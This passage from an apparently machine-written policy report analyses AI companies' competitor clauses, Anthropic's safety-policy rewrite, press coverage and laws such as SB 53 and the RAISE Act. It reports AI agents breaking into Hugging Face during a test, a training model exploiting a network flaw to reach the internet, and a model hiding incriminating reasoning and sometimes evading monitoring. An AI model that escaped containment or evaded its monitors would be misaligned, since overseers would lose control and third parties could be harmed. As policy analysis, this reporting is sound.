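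Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for the Centre for the Governance of AI, began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive as they studied it. They thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have damaged its reputation and might have led regulators to intervene. They also thought that an actual pause would have shown the world that a leading company took the danger seriously, and that a Risk Report in which Anthropic called the danger unacceptable and then justified the release would have much less effect.

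But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. As they saw it, the company had three choices. It could honour the pledge and fall behind. It could keep the pledge but use the footnote to escape it, which would tempt it to argue that its extra risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why, and publish more about its decisions. They preferred the third because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave in place a pledge it would not follow.

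The weakness of this argument is that the temptation Williams and Freund describe remains. Anthropic can still justify a release in a Risk Report by arguing that it adds little to the danger from competitors. The new rules make this reasoning more visible and involve the board in the most important cases, but Anthropic still writes the reports, and outside review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund acknowledge this, and they also wanted more promises that did not depend on anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff working on the roadmap's safety goals, or board approval before releasing any model above a set capability level.

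They also worried that other companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might now weaken them without adopting Risk Reports or roadmaps. In that case, Anthropic's response to a feared race to the bottom would have helped start one. But they welcomed the promise to match a competitor's better safeguards, and stressed that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard.

### How the press covered the rewrite

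TIME broke the story in an exclusive that included an interview with Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief scientist. CNN, Semafor, the Washington politics outlet The Hill, the London business newspaper City AM, the Indian Express, the technology site Futurism and PC Gamer also covered it. The coverage focused mainly on the pledge to pause.

The short version of the story, that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, is right about the general pledge. But that promise had never been unconditional, and Appendix A still commits the company to delay in two situations. Semafor's headline, "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", fits the promises about future models, but readers could think it means Anthropic had loosened the protections on Claude, which it had not.

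Another claim was that Anthropic would not stop if a rival had released a comparable model. This is true in the first scenario, since Anthropic no longer has a lead once a rival has caught up. But in the second, where every competitor at that level has strong safeguards, Anthropic has promised to delay until its own are as good. Anthropic can therefore continue after a comparable release only if at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards or Anthropic lacks strong evidence that they all have them. "Would not stop" also implies that Anthropic has decided to continue, rather than that it is allowed to. Anthropic's April edit was partly an attempt to correct that reading.

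Fortune's sentence on OpenAI's clause had also left out how well the rival protects its model. Without that detail, each company seems ready to copy any competitor, though both had limited their exceptions to careless rivals.

Anthropic's announcement may have contributed to the confusion. It describes the roadmap, the Risk Reports, and the split between company plans and industry recommendations, but it does not use the word "pause" or mention Appendix A. Reporters had to go to page 16 of the policy to find the three scenarios.

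The rewrite also came in the same week as a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of Claude. None of the reasons given in the policy or the announcement concerns the military, and a rewrite on this scale probably took much longer than a week to prepare, so the timing is weak evidence of a connection. The dispute may well have increased interest in the rewrite, since Anthropic was already in the news for the limits it set on its technology.

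### Compared with April 2025

Eight outlets were found that covered Anthropic's rewrite, and seven that mentioned OpenAI's clause. OpenAI's clause made headlines mainly in technology and business outlets, whereas Anthropic's change reached TIME, CNN and a computer gaming magazine.

Reporters also had a different subject. In 2025 they wrote about a clause that might one day let OpenAI lower its safeguards. In 2026 they wrote about a promise that Anthropic had publicised and then withdrawn, which was a simpler story, and an executive was willing to discuss it with a national magazine. Appendix A, the part that resembles a competitor clause, received less attention.

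The fairest comparison for OpenAI's clause is Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which worked in much the same way. OpenAI's clause made headlines within days of its announcement, but no news report on the footnote turned up from the sixteen months it was in force.

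## Whether any company has used its clause

Searches found no public statement by any company that it had used its competitor clause. OpenAI is the easiest to check because it promised, in section 4.3 of its policy, to acknowledge any adjustment. Anthropic has to explain in its Risk Reports when it relies on a comparison with competitors. Google DeepMind and Meta did not promise to announce anything, so outsiders can learn very little from their silence.

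### OpenAI's record up to the Astra release

The clause has been relevant to OpenAI's own products since at least 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. Searches for this report found no acknowledgement from either period that OpenAI had used the clause, but they concentrated on August to November 2026 and could have missed one in an earlier system card.

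In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a different model, had reached the Critical threshold. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. While its own requirements were delaying this important product, OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to argue that a rival's carelessness justified weaker protections.

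OpenAI announced stronger protections for Astra. In a test of attempts to get around its refusals on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. New detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and OpenAI said this monitoring takes roughly a fifth of the computing power used to run the model. The company did not acknowledge lowering a requirement or cite a rival's system in its posts of 18 August and 1 September or in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model. The full system card is much longer and could contain such a statement.

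In the overview, OpenAI did disclose that Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. One of OpenAI's protections therefore became less reliable because the model had changed, not because the company had relaxed a rule. Since OpenAI published this unwelcome news, it might also have been willing to admit to an adjustment, although that would have meant accusing a competitor too.

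Two lapses around the July break-in could also look like uses of the clause, but the reported explanations for them don't involve a rival. OpenAI had switched off its normal product safeguards for the test as part of the testing procedure, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It was also not monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

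### A Critical model under the old framework

In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. Searches found no updated version published before the Astra rating. In its announcement of that rating, OpenAI linked "Preparedness Framework" to its page on the April 2025 version.

OpenAI had announced the revision two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It wanted an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The revision would combine monitoring, security measures and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend), and apply them during training as well as after release. OpenAI also intended to involve outside organisations. The announcement did not mention marginal risk or rivals' safeguards, so readers could not tell whether OpenAI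 meant to keep the clause.

The details since then concern training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company's long-term aim is a safety case, the kind of detailed argument from evidence that the aviation and nuclear industries use. It said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", but did not make clear whether this was the revised Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

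There is also no new version among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page, which include an updated Model Spec (OpenAI's rules for how models should behave) and a tool for stopping AI workloads. The clause therefore seems to be unchanged, but only because OpenAI has not yet published a replacement.

Extending the framework to training would also make the clause harder to apply. Outsiders can test a rival's product, but they can't see how the rival isolates its experiments or monitors its models during training. If OpenAI kept the clause and applied it to these safeguards, it would have to confirm facts that companies usually disclose only after something goes wrong.

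The Astra release also raises the question of whether OpenAI followed its rule to halt work on a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards the model needs. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, continued smaller experiments under stricter controls, and restarted its largest run on 28 August, four days before it rated Astra Critical. When it announced the rating, it described the safeguards Astra needed against misuse and unauthorised actions.

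In OpenAI's defence, it had tightened security before restarting the run and had not yet found that Astra was Critical. But it had written that models "forecasted to reach" Critical need additional safeguards during development, and it had suspected since 7 August that Astra might qualify. If the partial pause did fall short of the rule, OpenAI would have breached its framework or read it generously. It would have used the clause only if it had relied on a rival's conduct.

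An adjustment at this level is also hard to spot because OpenAI had not published a detailed Critical standard beforehand that outsiders could use to judge its safeguards. They could see that Astra had stronger protections than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not whether OpenAI would have required even stronger ones if it had no competitors.

### What reporters wrote about the rewrite

Constantin's article of 18 August opened with the cost of the new monitoring and the admission that nobody had been monitoring the escaped model. Business Today, an Indian business magazine, presented the revision as a move to stricter safeguards. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, reported OpenAI's position that the changes were part of a wider tightening and not only a response to Hugging Face. Axios' September article covered the limits on Astra's cyber functions.

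The Free Press Journal, Axios and Help Net Security's August article on Astra do not mention the clause, and no mention turned up in The Next Web or Business Today. None of the five reported asking OpenAI whether it would keep the clause, though a reporter may have asked and not used the answer.

Reporters had chances to ask such a question. Pachocki told them that OpenAI had to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", a remark that both Indian publications reported. The clause was written for that situation, in which another company has a similar model and may protect it less well. The Free Press Journal also mentioned that Anthropic had found evidence of its own models breaching real systems during tests. A reporter could have asked whether OpenAI regarded that as a failure of comparable safeguards. OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face a month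 earlier, so it would have had trouble arguing that it was the more protective company.

Some of the coverage also described the framework in ways that made the clause easy to miss. The Next Web reported that most of the document dated from December 2023, and the Free Press Journal reported that much of it dated from 2023. The 2023 version contained nothing about rivals' safeguards. Help Net Security still listed harmful persuasion as one of the framework's risk areas, although OpenAI had removed it in the revision that added the clause.

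In April 2025, Fortune warned that OpenAI might consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Sixteen months later, OpenAI released a model at its Critical capability level without citing a rival, and none of the five articles mentioned the earlier warning. Reporters were probably following the company's announcements, as they had in 2025. This time OpenAI announced tighter safeguards and did not mention that its policy allows it to loosen them.

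*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. The dispute matters because someone at OpenAI would have to confirm a rival's failings before the company could use its clause.

### The pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped work again in September. The Chinese technology site ITHome reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that a model in training exploited a network configuration flaw on 20 September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. In November OpenAI wrote that it had paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its own safety standards.

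Searches found no article connecting the clause with the pauses or with the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. This is weak evidence about what reporters wrote, because the searches returned little of the press coverage of that decision. But reporters also had less reason to mention the clause, because OpenAI was accepting delays while its competitors could carry on.

OpenAI has since made the argument behind the clause in another form, calling for shared safety thresholds so that careful developers would not suffer commercially, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026). It pointed to its September pause as a case where it put safety first despite the competitive disadvantage. It also said it would rather give up building superintelligent AI than risk losing control of it, and urged other leading laboratories to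 adopt the same principle.

The clause and the call for shared thresholds both respond to the worry that a careful company will lose out to careless ones. The clause lets OpenAI lower its own protections, while shared thresholds would require other companies to raise theirs. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also proposes that laboratories act together and that governments change the laboratories' incentives. But a promise to give up superintelligence is easier to make before anyone can build it, and the clause remains in the framework.

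### Anthropic's rewrite as a possible use

Anthropic's case is less clear, because its February 2026 rewrite could count as a use of its old exception. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky described the exception as a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments, and the rewrite dropped one. According to Williams and Freund, the main justification for the rewrite also concerned competitors.

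The old exception required a rival whose actions posed a serious risk for the world, and Anthropic accused no developer of this. In the 8 July version of its policy, Anthropic still wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It changed the policy because of what rivals might do, which is a looser reason than the exception required. This was not a formal use of the clause, but critics can fairly say that concern about competitors led to a larger retreat than the exception had ever produced.

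### Mythos Preview and the Risk Reports

Using Appendix A would mean delaying work, while using OpenAI's clause would mean loosening safeguards. If neither of the first two scenarios applies, Anthropic would not need to announce anything.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to vetted partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing. This does not seem to be such a delay, because *Overview*, a summary of the system card, attributes the restriction to the model's cybersecurity abilities and not to the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Overview* reports that in one test the model turned previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 84% of the time, against 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

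That explanation fits the policy's text. Cyberattacks are not among its capability thresholds, and Appendix A's first two scenarios concern AI research, so Anthropic could be far ahead in hacking ability without triggering either. The episode is still relevant to the argument for competitor clauses, because Anthropic held back a valuable model when its policy did not require it to.

Searches found no statement by Anthropic on whether an Appendix A scenario applied to Mythos Preview or any later model. They could easily have missed one, because the company's safety documents are long, and its February 2026 Risk Report runs to more than 100 pages. Anthropic did acknowledge that Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than the models in that report, which obliged it to publish a discussion of how the new model changed the risks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos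 when required*, a post by an outside critic, disputes the timing of that discussion.

A later Risk Report, from August, includes a section on the benefits of Anthropic's operating as a frontier company, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The heading alone doesn't show whether the company was relying on marginal risk. Anthropic must discuss the benefits of continuing if it relies on marginal risk, but it must also explain in every Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks. Better evidence would be a comparison with competitors' safeguards, or a record that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to approve the report.

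### What outsiders can infer from the silence

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's silence is that it has never used the clause. But rivals' conduct may have affected a decision under section 4.2, which does not require an announcement, or OpenAI may have made an adjustment and broken its promise to acknowledge it. The searches may also have missed an acknowledgement.

OpenAI's silence is more reassuring if the company would be likely to announce a decision to accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's conduct. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance it has ever made such a decision. If OpenAI would announce 95% of these decisions, its silence lowers the chance to about 0.6% (0.005 ÷ 0.905). If it would announce only 30%, because it usually considered rivals under section 4.2, the chance falls only to about 7% (0.07 ÷ 0.97).

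Section 4.2 matters most for the Astra release, because OpenAI announced that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and the Safety Advisory Group may consider rivals' models when applying that test. OpenAI based its conclusion on its work to strengthen and test Astra's protections. It had promised to publish any decisive context, so if it kept that promise, a rival's model probably was not decisive, though it could have contributed.

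Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, so OpenAI could not easily have cited it as a careless release. This is modest evidence against the idea that a rival forced OpenAI to act. But other developers may have had less well-protected systems, including unreleased ones that only their own staff knew about.

OpenAI keeps internal records of the advisory group's decisions and reasoning. The records on Astra would show whether other companies' models affected the group's decision, but the framework doesn't give employees or the public a right to see the reasoning.

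## What lawmakers and regulators did

A congressional committee can demand records that OpenAI's employees and the public have no right to see, including the Safety Advisory Group's reasons for approving Astra's release. Searches found no official who had asked for these records because of a competitor clause. They also found no mention of such a clause in letters, hearing questions, speeches or reports from the US Congress, the California legislature, the European Parliament or Commission, the UK Parliament or the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The searches were few, so they are weak evidence that no such mention exists.

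Legislators have passed laws on safety policies in general since 2025, however, and those laws affect what a company could do with its clause.

### The nearest official statements

Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, came closest to addressing competitor clauses. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, he wrote that AI companies had failed to meet voluntary commitments and "undercut each other on safety to ship faster". In his example, one company spends six months on safety testing, while a rival spends three and launches first. The careful company loses customers, so it cuts its testing to three months, then two, then one.

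Critics of competitor clauses fear the same process, but Bores was writing about shorter testing and did not mention any clause. OpenAI's clause covers only safeguards, so it would not allow the cuts to testing in his example.

A few weeks after OpenAI published its clause, Bores said in a conference talk, *Frontier Model Safety*, that the RAISE Act would make companies set a baseline in their safety plans and stop them "changing it after the fact". A competitor clause is written permission to change that baseline later. OpenAI could reply that using the clause would not be a change because it published the exception in advance, an argument Bores did not address.

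On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligent AI at the request of the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath. According to the record on Parallel Parliament (2026), he cited an offer by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to support a pause if others did too. Unlike Google DeepMind's condition of February 2025, this was an offer to be more careful, and Hassabis was not describing company policy.

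The UK also has no law that officials could use to assess a competitor clause. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told a parliamentary committee that very few rules apply to developing AI. In a later Lords debate, which Westminster Brief reproduces, one speaker complained that the government had "hesitated" over AI safety legislation and asked whether it would regulate development as well as use.

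Officials in Brussels were mostly concerned with access to AI models. Anthropic appeared before the European Parliament's internal market committee on 14 July 2026, less than five months after it rewrote its safety policy. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* described a discussion of American control over the most advanced models. The privacy association IAPP reported that the Commission's talks with OpenAI in May concerned access to a model that could find security flaws.

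Before OpenAI's competitor clause existed, five US senators, including Schatz and Luján, asked the company for documents showing how it planned to meet the voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden administration. In August 2026, senators gave the Trump administration 30 days to explain how it decides to limit access to advanced models (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked about the government's standards for restricting models, not the companies' own.

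### What drew official action instead

In August 2025 a group of UK parliamentarians wrote a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing a full safety report. The company deleted the condition about other developers from its safety policy the following month, but no evidence links the deletion to the letter.

In response to the break-in at Hugging Face, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) called on Congress on 29 July 2026 to investigate at once and to examine whether frontier system testing needed stronger legal safeguards. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios. No report was found that his inquiry covers section 4.3. If Hawley asked for the advisory group's records, though, the inquiry could be the most direct way for an official to learn whether rivals'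 conduct has affected OpenAI's decisions.

In the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, the state legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws cited the breach and Astra's Critical rating. They asked the leading companies to agree at once on a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". In their letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, they specified that the companies should negotiate the framework jointly and that third parties should be able to verify it.

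Such an agreement would address the weakest point in OpenAI's clause, which is that it provides no way to inspect a rival's safeguards. Independent verifiers with access to every company could inspect them and check OpenAI's claim to be the more protective company. The legislators were not proposing a substitute for law, and they could not require any company to take part.

Officials may have acted on these events because each was a specific act with a date, whereas a competitor clause is a permission that no company is known to have used. Officials may also have missed the clauses because of how the companies described their own policies. In a post on AI policy that mentions Astra, OpenAI promised to slow or stop systems that it could not sufficiently safeguard, "as required per our preparedness framework". That sentence does not mention section 4.3, so a legislative aide who relied on it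 would not learn about the section.

### California's SB 53

California was the first US state to regulate safety policies. Under SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, the largest frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. According to a California State Senate press release, the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. The law also protects employees who reveal violations.

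The law largely lets companies decide what their frameworks contain. Staff at the California State Assembly wrote that an earlier draft "does not prescribe any particular standards" for safety plans. A company could therefore include a competitor clause, but it would have to publish the clause. A company that used its clause as written would still be following its framework.

The law has more effect on a company that promises a safeguard without exceptions and later drops it because of a rival. That company would violate its framework unless it changed the text, and it would have to explain the change within 30 days. By then it might already have released a model with weaker protections.

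Anthropic broadened its exception in October 2024 without noting this in its change log, and OpenAI described its new clause as a clarification. If SB 53 had applied to those documents and the changes counted as material, both companies would have had to justify them publicly.

SB 53 also limits one kind of marginal-risk argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes dangers from information that people can already get in a similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model such as GPT-6 or Claude). A company can therefore cite a textbook under this exception, but not a rival's chatbot.

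Under SB 53, California has little power to intervene if a company lawfully lowers its safeguards and the result is dangerous. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticised the law for having no emergency response. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, companies must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. These reports follow an incident, so they would not reveal a decision to loosen safeguards unless something went wrong.

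### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. According to Bores's article, it required companies that spend more than $100 million on training the most capable models to publish a safety plan, follow it, disclose serious incidents, and hold back any model that their own tests showed would unreasonably risk catastrophic harm. Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill* gave mass casualties or billion-dollar damage as examples of such harm.

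The ban on release could have overridden a competitor clause. If OpenAI's tests had shown an unreasonable risk, the company could not have released the model just because a rival had released a similar one. Much would have depended on how a court interpreted the word "unreasonably". OpenAI might have argued that its release was reasonable because attackers already had the rival's model. Bores probably would have rejected that argument, since he compared the companies with tobacco firms that knew their cigarettes caused cancer and sold them anyway.

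The final act does not include the ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, with duties to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Bores called it legislation to "begin setting the rules of the road" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. Like SB 53, it seems to let a company write a competitor clause as long as the public can read it.

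Bores had told the IAPP that his bill largely copied promises companies had already made, including at the Seoul summit. The amended version is weaker than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because it does not ban releasing a model that is too dangerous.

An early version of Bores's bill also required an audit by a third party that the company chose, but he left it off his later list. Illinois took up the idea in 2026 with SB 315, the first US law to require third-party safety auditors, according to a California State Senate press release.

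An audit that checks only whether a company followed its published plan would pass an adjustment made under a competitor clause in that plan. Requiring an outside auditor to test the company's reasons as well would limit the clause more, because OpenAI would have to show how it had confirmed a rival's failings and why it believed the overall risk had not meaningfully risen.

Bores also described a Rhode Island proposal that set no safety standards but would have made developers strictly liable for harm from their models, even if they had taken reasonable care. A company that loosened its safeguards because of a rival would then have to pay for any harm its own model caused, so it would have less reason to copy a careless competitor. Courts would still have to decide which model had caused the harm, as with the asbestos mines.

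### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU regulates the same companies through its binding AI Act and a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter covers systemic risks, the EU's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Measure 2.1, for example, requires signatories to follow a set process for identifying these risks that considers the model's capabilities and other sources of danger. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the chapter's requirements with the policies of eight companies.

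A signatory must then decide whether the risks from its model are acceptable, and may go ahead only if they are. It writes its own criteria, so the Code does not ban considering rivals' models outright. But the decision concerns the risks from the company's own model. A company that accepted weaker safeguards because a competitor's were worse would have to defend its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office.

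The Code does allow companies to compare models for a different purpose, to justify less testing and reporting on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be another company's model, but only if its risks have already been judged acceptable and the company making the comparison knows enough about its safeguards. A careless rival's model, the kind that triggers OpenAI's clause, would not qualify.

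Under the EU's rules, the AI Office would learn more than the public. According to the California State Senate's press release, companies submit their EU safety plans privately, while California requires less detailed documents but makes companies publish them. An EU official might therefore see that a rival's model had influenced a decision, while outsiders saw only a general statement about acceptable risk. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so its "uniquely enable" threshold is subject to the AI Act but not to the Code's detailed commitments.

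### The documents companies wrote for the law

These laws apply to whichever document a company uses to comply. OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 for California and the EU, rather than its Preparedness Framework. The two documents overlap, and OpenAI says that together they set out its practices. It keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

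The governance framework contains no competitor clause. Even if a rival has released something similar, a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels "is not deployed" unless OpenAI adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

This is stricter than the Preparedness Framework in one way. California law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and OpenAI adopts those figures in the governance framework. Section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework covers only harm that starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries. In a hypothetical case, looser safeguards might raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100 people from 0.1% to 0.5% without changing the chance of one that kills thousands. That would satisfy section 4.3's condition on overall risk, but OpenAI would have to count the increase under the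 governance framework.

But OpenAI sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and rivals' models could still affect its judgement. Its assessments draw on tests, expert advice, "market analyses" and "insights from other deployed models". The last two phrases may mean only that OpenAI learns from experience with released systems. But they are loose enough for OpenAI to reason that its own model adds little to what attackers already have, as it could under section 4.2 of the Preparedness Framework.

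The governance framework is also vague about safeguards against misuse. It lists monitoring, automated detection and human review among the techniques OpenAI relies on, but sets no minimum strength for any of them. OpenAI could therefore weaken one without changing the document, and would then have no material change to explain.

Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also wrote two documents, a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and its Responsible Scaling Policy. He took this as evidence that Anthropic would write one document for the law and another "for real". It is unclear whether the compliance framework repeats any of the three scenarios in Appendix A. If it does not, the state could not enforce Anthropic's published promises to delay as part of that framework.

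Companies can reasonably argue for keeping voluntary policies separate from legally binding documents, because lawyers would advise against ambitious promises if every promise in a voluntary policy became binding. But the separation also puts the competitor clause, and the conditions that limit its use, in the document that is harder to enforce.

### If OpenAI used section 4.3 in January 2027

Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model in January 2027 that meets OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, with few safeguards. OpenAI confirms this and announces that it will release a new High model without the human review of suspicious accounts it would normally require. It keeps its automated monitoring and shares evidence that its safeguards are still more protective than the rival's.

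| Rules | Could OpenAI go ahead? | What would it have to disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's section 4.3 | Yes, if overall severe risk does not meaningfully rise and OpenAI stays more protective than the rival | A public acknowledgement and evidence that it is more protective |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable under its governance framework | A report on the new model, and reasons for any material change to the framework |
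| New York's RAISE Act as amended | Probably | Its published safety plan |
| The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, never in force | No, if its own tests showed an unreasonable risk | Its published safety plan |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Probably | Whatever the auditor must examine |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if it can justify the risk as acceptable | A detailed report, mostly to officials |

In California, whether OpenAI had broken its own governance framework would depend on why it called the remaining risk acceptable. If it believed that automated monitoring was enough by itself, it would have a straightforward defence. If it accepted the risk only because the rival's model was already available, the attorney general could argue that OpenAI had broken the framework, which has no such exception. OpenAI could reply that it had listed other deployed models among its sources of evidence. Nobody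 has tested that argument in court.

None of these laws clearly requires a company to tell the public that it has lowered a safeguard because of a competitor. OpenAI's announcement would come from its own policy, so staying silent would break a voluntary promise. OpenAI could also violate another part of SB 53, which bars materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A report on the new model that still described the old protections would be an obvious example, and a false claim to be more protective than the rival might be another.

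OpenAI would have further duties in Europe if it lowered safeguards on a model it had already released, such as Astra. Under the governance framework, it must update its report on a model when the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined", which could happen if it removed a protection it had relied on. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for its models in the EU, would need to be able to explain why the risk was still acceptable.

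### Common rules as an alternative

Companies justify competitor clauses partly by arguing that one careful developer cannot protect the public alone. Rules that applied to every company would weaken that argument, and during 2026 many people at the companies asked for them. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, the signatories argued that competitive pressure stops any company or country from slowing down alone.

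Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for legislation since 2025. That June he wrote in the New York Times that companies might need a legal incentive to keep disclosing their safety work, because their interests could change as models grew more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. Eight months later Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, citing the lack of government action as one reason.

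Anthropic published a fuller proposal in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, outside specialists would have to test the most capable models for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed unacceptable risk, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

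The proposed rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds protect small companies from heavy costs, but a smaller developer could release a dangerous model without the required safeguards, and OpenAI could still cite that release under its clause. Anthropic proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year because it expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time.

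OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, reviewed it that month. OpenAI's proposals included tests for severe risks, third-party audits and safety reports that readers could compare across companies. Comparable reports would supply some of the evidence about rivals' safeguards that section 4.3 requires. But the institute objected that the most important requirements rely on methods that do not yet exist. If nobody can reliably compare safeguards, regulators will struggle to enforce a common standard, just as OpenAI would struggle to use its clause.

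### Amodei's five principles

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and a pace of development tied to safety. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the fifth would let the authorities stop a company from training or using a model whose abilities had passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

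A law like this could make a competitor clause useless above those limits. The authorities could block the careless rival, so fewer releases would trigger the clause. They could also block a company that wanted to use the clause, because a rival's failings would not improve that company's own safeguards. Both outcomes depend on whether the authorities can measure abilities and safeguards.

Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop the next one. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference of 46 to 76 days is a rough measure of how much longer it would wait if other companies had to do the same. The two lists of safeguards in its February policy reflect the same distinction between acting alone and acting under a common rule.

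Anthropic has also accepted a larger delay without a law requiring it. It postponed the start of training for its next major model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. InfoCom's account does not connect it with any scenario in Appendix A, so this looks like another case of Anthropic holding back for reasons outside the competitor commitments.

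According to InfoCom, Amodei argued that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. This is a strong argument for legislation, but an awkward one for Anthropic, which had withdrawn a prominent commitment of its own nine months earlier.

Foreign developers are the main difficulty for any national rule. President Trump has argued that strict regulation could let China catch up, and a Chinese company's release could trigger OpenAI's clause regardless of what American law required. To address this, Amodei proposes restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and ending remote access from China to data centres, so that American companies have enough of a lead to be careful. This resembles the first scenario in Appendix A, where Anthropic's duty to delay lasts only as long as its lead.

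### The White House accord

Two months before Amodei's essay, the companies agreed to a weaker set of common promises. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The signatories include all four companies whose competitor clauses this report examines in detail.

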